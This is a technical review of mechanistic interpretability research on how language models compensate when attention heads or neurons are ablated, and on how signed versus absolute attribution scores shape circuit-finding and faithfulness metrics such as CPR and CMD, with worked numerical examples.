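Later studies found a smaller role for normalization. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, and normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, checked three neurons that compensated strongly for a disturbed earlier neuron. Normalization could explain at most 4.5% of the change in their contributions. All three neurons went from opposing the answer to supporting it, and rescaling cannot reverse a sign. The smaller effects are unsurprising, because both studies measured effects as a difference between answers, and Ahmad and colleagues shifted a neuron's value instead of deleting a whole head.

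### Whether compensation switches on

Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation only changes the input to the later components, which keep doing what they always do. The term "self-repair" instead suggests a mechanism that starts working when something breaks.

To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers moved their values in steps from the ordinary value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the right verdict and fitted a line:

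$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues found a steady slope in 68 of the 81 later directions they tested. In 52 of them $\gamma$ was negative, so the contribution rose gradually as the earlier signal weakened, and they call these directions "counterweights". A mechanism that switched on when the signal was lost would have given a flat response followed by a jump.

The researchers repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, moving Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 towards their values on a prompt with the names swapped. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven responded roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was a backup head's, at −0.127. Head 11.10 responded linearly only when the researchers also controlled head 10.7. Head 11.10's slope then became nearly four times as steep, which is further evidence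 that the two suppressors affect each other.

The evidence for a gradual response is stronger than the evidence for a straight line, because most of the points used to check the line lay between points used to fit it, and a slightly curved line predicted them better. A component with a negative slope isn't necessarily a suppressor. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.1$, a head contributes +0.4 in the intact model and +0.5 at the neutral midpoint, so it supports the answer throughout. The seven counterweights include a Name Mover, head 10.0. A negative slope shows that a component compensates, and its contribution in the intact model shows whether it does so by suppressing less or by supporting more.

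### Smaller models may compensate more

Gupta and colleagues split the loss after an ablation into exact parts. If the removed heads contributed $D$, the readout falls by

$$D - R - B - N,$$

where $R$ is the rise in the copy-suppression heads' contribution, $B$ is the net rise in all other components' contributions, and $N$ is the part due to normalization. On IOI in GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads normally took 0.41 logits off the right name's lead. After the researchers zeroed the ten strongest retrieval heads, 0.32 of that suppression disappeared. Other components supplied another 0.51, and the total compensation was 0.97, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

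These parts don't correspond exactly to suppression and backup. Gupta and colleagues counted only attention heads as suppressors, so an MLP neuron that stops opposing the answer adds to $B$. The 0.32 is therefore best read as the share due to the identified heads, not to all suppression.

The balance differed greatly across the Pythia models. To compare them fairly, the researchers estimated what happens when the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits in each model:

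| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 logits | about 0.2 logits |
| Loss offset by weaker suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Change in the readout | +0.05 | −0.38 |

In the smallest model, ablating the promoters removed half a logit of support for the correct name but slightly increased its lead. A researcher looking only at the ablation shift would label these promoters weak suppressors. In the largest model, ablation reduced the lead by about three quarters of the expected amount.

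The smaller models have more suppression to remove. In the four smallest of the six models, the correct name's average lead, measured with the logit lens, rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models need less late correction, but they haven't tested this by intervention.

The trend comes from one task, and model size isn't the only factor. When McGrath and colleagues ablated whole middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model during factual recall, the model restored about 70% of the loss. Still, self-repair results from GPT-2 small shouldn't be applied to a large model without new measurements.

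### Telling the explanations apart

The same ablation shift of −1.5 has a different cause in each of these three imaginary networks. The middle one is the example worked through above.

| | Opposing parts removed together | Suppressor weakens | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions removed | +3 and −1.5 | +3 | +3 |
| Their signed sum | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ablation shift | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
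| Shift with later components frozen | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Responding component, before and after | none | −2, then −0.5 | 0, then +1.5 |
| Shift from removing that component alone | | +2 | 0 |

The simplest check is to compare the signed sum with the ablation shift. If the sum is small, the set contains opposing parts and needs splitting. If the sum is large and the shift is small, the rest of the network has compensated. If the shift is larger than the sum, the removed components also contributed through later components, or the ablation disrupted those later components. Suppression and compensation can occur together, so a small sum doesn't rule out compensation.

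If the two figures disagree, path patching can locate the cause. One saves the later components' outputs from an ordinary run, removes the promoter, and puts the saved outputs back so that those components can't respond. Freezing all of them and the normalization scale only recovers the direct effect, so the useful tests freeze some parts and let others recompute:

- With all later components frozen and the scale free to change, any remaining compensation comes from normalization.
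- With only the suspected suppressors frozen, the loss grows if their weakening had been hiding it. In the middle network, it grows from 1.5 to 3.
- With only the suspected backups frozen, the loss grows if they had been taking over.

To separate suppression from compensation, path patching must also block the routes through MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues' version leaves open. Gupta and colleagues tested backups by taking the heads that responded most to the ablation and holding their outputs at their ordinary values. As a control, they did the same with heads that barely responded. The backups protected the answer at every model size, even where overall compensation was small.

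Lieberum and colleagues also describe how to change a single connection by subtracting the earlier component's original output from a later component's input and adding the replacement. All other components still receive the original output. If a suppressor weakens when only its own input is changed this way, it responds to the promoter directly rather than through another component.

Measuring each later component's direct contribution before and after the ablation distinguishes released suppression from compensation. Suppression has been released if a contribution goes from clearly negative to less negative, while a component whose contribution goes from near zero to positive is a backup. Both measurements should use the normalization scale from the intact run, or the change in scale will appear as a small change in every component. If no component's contribution changes but the readout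 still falls less than expected, the change in scale is the cause. The measurements have to cover individual heads and neurons, not whole layers.

Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the normalization scale during it. Some compensation may be a side effect of putting the model in internal states it never normally has. This can't explain all of it, because Gupta and colleagues saw compensation when they stored ten heads' weights at low precision in Pythia-410M and left the heads running. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the readout fell by only 0.54. The researchers had, however, deliberately chosen a crude form of rounding.

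### Removing promoters with suppressors present and absent

The last test is to remove the promoters twice, once with the suppressors in place and once with them removed. If the loss is much larger with the suppressors removed, they had been hiding it. Erramilli ran the necessary ablations on IOI in GPT-2 small, grouping the heads into three Name Movers, two Negative Name Movers and eight backups. The table gives average shifts over eight kinds of prompt and 128 pairs of names. Some entries are derived from Erramilli's other figures, and the signs are reversed so that a negative number means a loss.

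| Heads removed | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | −0.30 | +0.12 |
| Negative Name Movers | +2.27 | +2.34 |
| Both groups | +0.14 | +0.77 |
| Name Movers, with the negative heads already gone | −2.13 | −1.57 |

With the negative heads in place, mean-ablating the Name Movers lowers the readout by only 0.30 logits. Without them, it lowers the readout by 2.13 logits, about seven times as much. Zero-ablating the three Name Movers, the main promoters of the right name, even raises the average readout slightly, and the readout falls only when the negative heads are also removed.

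Under mean ablation, the two separate shifts add up to a predicted joint shift of +1.97, so the interaction is −1.83. When the Name Movers are absent, the negative heads have little left to suppress, so removing them no longer helps much. Zero ablation, however, gave interactions close to zero in Wang's main settings.

Backups also produce a negative interaction. On one prompt template, removing the Name Movers lowered the readout by 0.46 logits, removing the backups lowered it by 0.35, and removing both lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum. Suppressors and backups therefore can't be told apart by the sign of the interaction, but they can be by removing each group alone, which raises the readout for suppressors and lowers it for backups.

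Erramilli then tested which interactions help to predict new ablations, using 240 combinations of removed heads on 256 pairs of names. The baseline predicted each shift from the number of heads removed in each group, with no interaction between groups. Adding one interaction at a time gave these errors on combinations held out from the fit:

| Interaction added | Average error (logits) |
|---|---|
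| None | 0.386 |
| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | 0.259 |
| Name Movers and backups | 0.377 |
| Backups and Negative Name Movers | 0.386 |
| All three | 0.236 |

Including the interaction between promoters and suppressors cuts the prediction error by a third, while including the one between promoters and backups barely changes it. On this task, knowing whether the suppressors have anything to suppress is more useful for predicting an ablation's effect than knowing whether the backups are available. The comparison covers only these three groups, which earlier work had identified, and the results depend on which combinations of heads Erramilli chose to remove.

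In the experiment with whole groups, interactions between pairs of groups didn't explain the full effect. An interaction among all three remained, of about 0.32 logits with mean ablation and 0.60 with zero ablation. Even the 2.13-logit drop from removing the Name Movers probably understates their contribution, because the backups were still in place.

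## Building a circuit from signed scores

The groups of heads in Erramilli's experiment came from a circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out largely by hand. Automated methods instead score every component or connection in a network, keep a subset, and run the model with everything else ablated to see how much of the behaviour remains. The sign of a score can be lost at any of these steps, so two circuits built from the same scores may contain very different parts.

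### Scoring, selection and evaluation

Most recent methods score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later component or to the final logits. Scoring edges separately is useful because a head can have opposite effects through different edges. On IOI, head 10.7's edge to the output lowers the correct name's lead, but its edge to head 11.10 should raise that lead because it leaves 11.10 with less to suppress.

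Edge attribution patching applies the gradient estimate described earlier to edges. For the edge from component $i$ to component $j$, the score is

$$I_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial R}{\partial h_j},$$

where $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are component $i$'s outputs on the original and altered prompts, $h_j$ is the input to component $j$, and $R$ is the readout. The subtraction runs in the opposite direction to the ablation shift, so a positive score marks an edge that supports the answer. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

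A method can build a circuit by selecting the most positive scores first or the largest absolute values first. Some methods discard the sign before selection. For example, *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) takes the absolute value of each edge's score, so its selection can't distinguish supporting edges from opposing ones.

### CPR and CMD

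Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuit-finding methods on common tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted the components that improve performance, while others wanted every component with a measurable effect, whether it helps or hurts. A few searched for one kind of circuit but evaluated it as the other.

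The benchmark has a separate measure for each goal, both based on the same ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(C)$ is the readout when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(N)$ is the full model's readout, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the readout with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model's readout. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of all edges, the two measures are

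$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

The formulas don't specify how to choose the circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's code selects circuits by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. A method's CPR and CMD therefore usually describe different circuits.

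CPR and CMD mainly reflect large circuits. The benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines. The circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight, while the four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer share about 1.4%. If every circuit except the full model recovered nothing, CPR would be 0.25 and CMD 0.75. Circuits made of randomly chosen edges get exactly these scores on IOI in GPT-2 small. The curve is more useful than either score for finding a circuit small enough to study.

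### How promoters alone exceed the full model

The six components from the earlier example contribute +3, +2, +1, +0.5, −2.5 and −2, for a readout of 2. Suppose their contributions add up and ablating all of them gives a readout of 0. The faithfulness of any subset is then its sum divided by 2.

| Components kept | Signed order | Faithfulness | Absolute order | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
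| 1 | a | 1.5 | a | 1.5 |
| 2 | a, b | 2.5 | a, e | 0.25 |
| 3 | a, b, c | 3 | a, e, b | 1.25 |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | 3.25 | a, e, b, f | 0.25 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, f | 2.25 | a, e, b, f, c | 0.75 |
| 6 | all | 1 | all | 1 |

The four promoters alone have a faithfulness of 3.25, because the circuit has no suppressors to offset them. Adding components to an empty circuit in signed order gives a CPR of 2.17, compared with 0.75 in absolute order. But the signed order's circuits are further from the full model, with a CMD of 1.33 compared with 0.5.

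Values above 1 are normal. With the standard selection method, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.62 for Gemma-2 2B on IOI, so on average the circuits favoured the right name more than five times as strongly as the full model did. Missing suppressors may not account for all the excess, since ablating most of a network also changes its normalization and the inputs to the remaining parts.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of exactly 1. Uniform gradient sampling, which is trained to select edges that preserve the model's output, comes close on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. On a leaderboard sorted by CPR, it would rank below methods that score more than 2, although its circuits reproduce the model's readout almost perfectly.

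### Whether a faithful circuit needs its suppressors

The promoters-only circuit has a faithfulness of 3.25, which is much further from 1 than that of any circuit in the absolute order. This supports the warning from McDougall and colleagues about methods that find only positive components.

But a circuit can also reach a faithfulness of 1 without any suppressors. Component b contributes +2, the same as the full readout, so b alone scores 1. The contributions of the omitted components, which include the strongest promoter and both suppressors, happen to sum to zero. McDougall and colleagues are therefore right about explanations of how the model works, but the faithfulness ratio will not always reveal the omission.

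The original IOI circuit has the same problem. Its logit difference is about 0.46 below the full model's with its two Negative Name Mover Heads and 0.51 above it without them. The circuit's distance from the full model therefore barely changes when these heads are included, even though they are among the most influential in the task.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object to CMD from the other direction. Their method, GIM, corrects gradient scores for a form of compensation inside attention heads. If a head splits its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information, removing either one makes no difference because the other takes over its share, so both appear unimportant. GIM computes the gradient as if the attention were more evenly spread, which better approximates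 the effect of disturbing several positions at once. It also holds the normalization scale fixed and halves gradients that pass through a product of two signals, which would otherwise count the same input twice.

GIM's average CPR is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best EAP-IG variant tested, but the two methods are about equal on CMD. Edin and colleagues argue that CMD penalizes methods for correctly detecting negative components. A strong suppressor has a large absolute score, so it enters the circuit early and lowers faithfulness.

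This can happen. Take three promoters that contribute +1 each and a suppressor that contributes −2, for a readout of 1:

| How the components are chosen | Faithfulness at sizes 1 to 4 | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute order, suppressor scored correctly | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 1.63 |
| Absolute order, suppressor wrongly scored 0 | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 0.88 |
| Correct scores, suppressor added third | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 0.63 |

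Edin and colleagues say that the method that misses the suppressor gets the better CMD, but this isn't always the case. In the six-component example, wrongly scoring suppressor e as 0 raises CMD from 0.5 to 0.88, because the circuits then overshoot.

The last row of the table shows that the penalty comes from the selection rule. With the same correct scores, adding the suppressor later gives the lowest CMD of the three. CMD measures distance from the full model in both directions, so a method could use the signs of the scores to identify suppressors and balance its circuits, but ranking by absolute score discards those signs.

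Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it distinguishes positive scores from negative ones better. This is plausible, since suppressors correctly given negative scores go to the end of the signed ranking and stay out of the heavily weighted half-size circuit. Comparing the signs of GIM's scores with the effects of patching the edges would test this explanation directly.

### Setting a minimum share of promoters

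Nikankin and colleagues found that selecting edges by absolute score can include too many edges with negative scores. They instead set a minimum share $p$ of positive edges. To build a circuit of $k$ edges, they first take the $pk$ most positive edges, then fill the remaining places by absolute score.

In the six-component example, with four places and $p = 0.75$, the rule picks a, b and c, then e. Faithfulness is 1.75, compared with 0.25 for the absolute order. The first is 0.75 above 1 and the second is 0.75 below, so the rule helps only if $p$ suits the task. Nikankin and colleagues tried values of $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9 and used validation prompts to choose one for each model and task.

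They also looked at edges whose sign was unstable. Across ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. To remove such edges, they drew $\tau$ resamples with replacement, calculated each edge's mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and kept the edge only if the interval

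$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lay wholly on one side of a threshold.

This filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the score's uncertainty, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow when $\tau = 10$. With a threshold of zero, an edge with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would pass as reliably positive, although its score would be negative in about one resample in six. Drawing more resamples would make the filter even more lenient.

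The table shows how each change affected CMD on the validation prompts, where lower is better:

| Model and task | Standard selection | Minimum share of promoters | Stable signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
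| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

The ratio rule nearly halved CMD for GPT-2 small but made it worse in three of the six settings. Keeping only edges with stable signs raised CPR in all six, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 small, but worsened CMD in four. Filtering out uncertain edges seems to help find promoters but also to remove connections that the model needs as a group to behave normally.

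For the test prompts, Nikankin and colleagues combined the ratio rule with integer programming, which searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score instead of adding edges one at a time. CMD improved by less than 5% in each of four settings, but the average over all six worsened slightly, from 0.075 to 0.077. The circuits barely improved even though integer programming was much better at maximizing the total score. They take this as a sign that the scores don't match the edges' true importance.

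### Learning a gate for every head

Scoring edges one at a time can't show how they work in combination. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead adjust all of a model's attention heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact), leave the model's weights alone, and train the gates to make the correct text more likely. The gates $G$ minimize

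$$\mathcal L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y\mid x;\,G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the correct continuation, and $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, and Nam and colleagues clip it so that it stays a minor influence.

Without the last term, a gate near 1 could mean either that the head is essential or that it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore train the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue training from that point twice, once with a positive $\lambda$ that nudges gates open to give $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$ that nudges them shut to give $G^-$.

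| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

Facilitating and interfering heads correspond to promoters and suppressors when the readout is the log-probability of the correct text, but a head's role depends on how the other heads' gates are set. Because training can close the gate of any head that lowers this readout, the method searches for the best-performing set of heads rather than one that reproduces the intact model. In this respect it is closer to CPR than to CMD.

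To validate the labels, Nam and colleagues started from $G^+$ in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, opened and closed individual gates in order of score, and compared the effects. Closing the gates of facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, closing those of interfering heads made it more likely, and closing those of irrelevant heads changed little. This confirms that the labels predict the effects of ablation, but the test is not independent, because training had already adjusted the gates to raise the same log-probability.

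Activation patching gives separate evidence for the facilitating label. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads that patching had linked to function vectors or to abstract rules such as "A, B, A" had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. The researchers used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 training runs. They did not make a similar comparison for interfering heads.

The labels vary greatly between runs. The table gives the percentage of heads in Llama-3.1-8B with a score of at least 0.5 over ten runs:

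| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

On syntax, more than half of the heads are interfering in at least one run, but no head is interfering in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This fits the compensation results, in which a suppressor's effect depended on whether the promoters were present. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a head is a suppressor in the intact model.

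### When a higher score picks the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores can be used to identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit by the KL divergence between its output and the full model's. They then checked on new prompts how often the circuit's answer matched the full model's or, for a task on comparing years, whether the answer was valid. A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on this second test.

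The table shows misranked pairs among circuits found by four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained models. The ablated connections carried values from other prompts.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss from choosing the wrong circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Misranking was common, but the average loss was small. The problem was more serious when Geng and colleagues scored the circuits with the ablated connections set to zero, which misranked 42.9% of Edge-SP pairs, with an average loss of 11.75 points. With ordinary resampling, misranking rates were similar whether circuits were scored by KL divergence, logit differences or probability differences.

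Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the ablation, which changes the inputs that the remaining components receive. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's values on some of the ablated connections. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both the prompts used to find it and new ones. This shows that the ranking depends on what surrounds the circuit. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the result needs to be compared with a similar search on correctly ranked pairs, which might also reverse many rankings. The restored values may also supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

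Suppressors may also explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a task has two answers, and the full model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%. A circuit without suppressors gives that answer 95% on every prompt. A second circuit, which includes them, gives it 70% on nine prompts out of ten and 45% on the tenth. The first circuit always picks the same answer as the model, but its average KL divergence is 0.32. The second picks the same answer only 90% of the time, with a divergence of 0.01. Geng and colleagues would count this pair as misranked, even though the second circuit matches the model's confidence better.

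Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria can differ, and that matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the same mechanism. They built their EAP circuits by ranking edges by absolute score, so the circuits could contain suppressors, but they don't separate misranked pairs by the sign of their edges. Doing so would show how much of the misranking comes from circuits that get the answer right with the wrong confidence.

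### An absolute version of CPR

Lee and colleagues changed the evaluation step to allow for components that work against the readout. They were looking for circuits in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that affect how useful an example is for training. Such circuits can help or harm, so they took absolute values:

$$\text{Abs-CPR} = \frac{|T_{\text{circuit}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|}{|T_{\text{full}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|}.$$

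$T$ is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, measured with only the circuit intact, with a corrupted input, and with the full model. Unlike the original CPR, which is an area, this score is for one circuit size.

Contributions inside the circuit cancel before the formula takes the absolute value, so it can't capture the circuit's total causal contribution regardless of direction, as Lee and colleagues say it does. In the six-component example, a and e together score only 0.25, although both are strong. The two suppressors alone score 2.25, and a circuit that exactly reversed the model's preference would score a perfect 1.

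The circuits scored well above random edge sets of the same size, which shows that they affect the readout. Without the sign, the score can't show whether they support or oppose the correct answer. Reporting the signed ratio next to the absolute one would show which they do.

### Matching the selection to the question

The components with the most positive scores are the candidates for what the model needs to give this answer, and removing them from the intact model tests whether it needs them. A high CPR isn't a substitute for this test, because it shows what the promoters can do when most of the suppressors are gone. In Oskin's experiments, the strongest promoters alone were rarely enough to reproduce the prediction.

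A circuit meant to reproduce the model's behaviour needs a balance of promoters and suppressors that brings its readout close to the full model's. The ratio rule is one way to find that balance, provided that the share is tuned on separate prompts. CMD is the better of the two benchmark measures for this purpose, but a circuit can still match the model overall while missing parts whose effects cancel. It helps to report omitted support and omitted opposition separately, and to compare output probabilities as well as answers.

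**What could one remove to change the behaviour?** The answer depends on the direction of the change, so a list ranked by absolute score has to be split by sign first. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test the effect of removing a circuit with a measure they call completeness. They ablate the circuit $C$ itself and keep everything else, written $\overline{C}$:

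$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The ideal completeness score is 0, which means that removing the circuit has the same effect on the readout as removing everything. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to the ideal scores for both faithfulness and completeness on the task of choosing verbs that agree with their subjects.

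A circuit can pass both tests and still leave out important components. In the six-component example, b alone has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the other five components add up to zero. Removing b eliminates the model's preference for the right answer, but so would removing a, c and f together. Neither test on b would reveal the two suppressors. Finding them requires ablating the promoters and suppressors outside the circuit separately.
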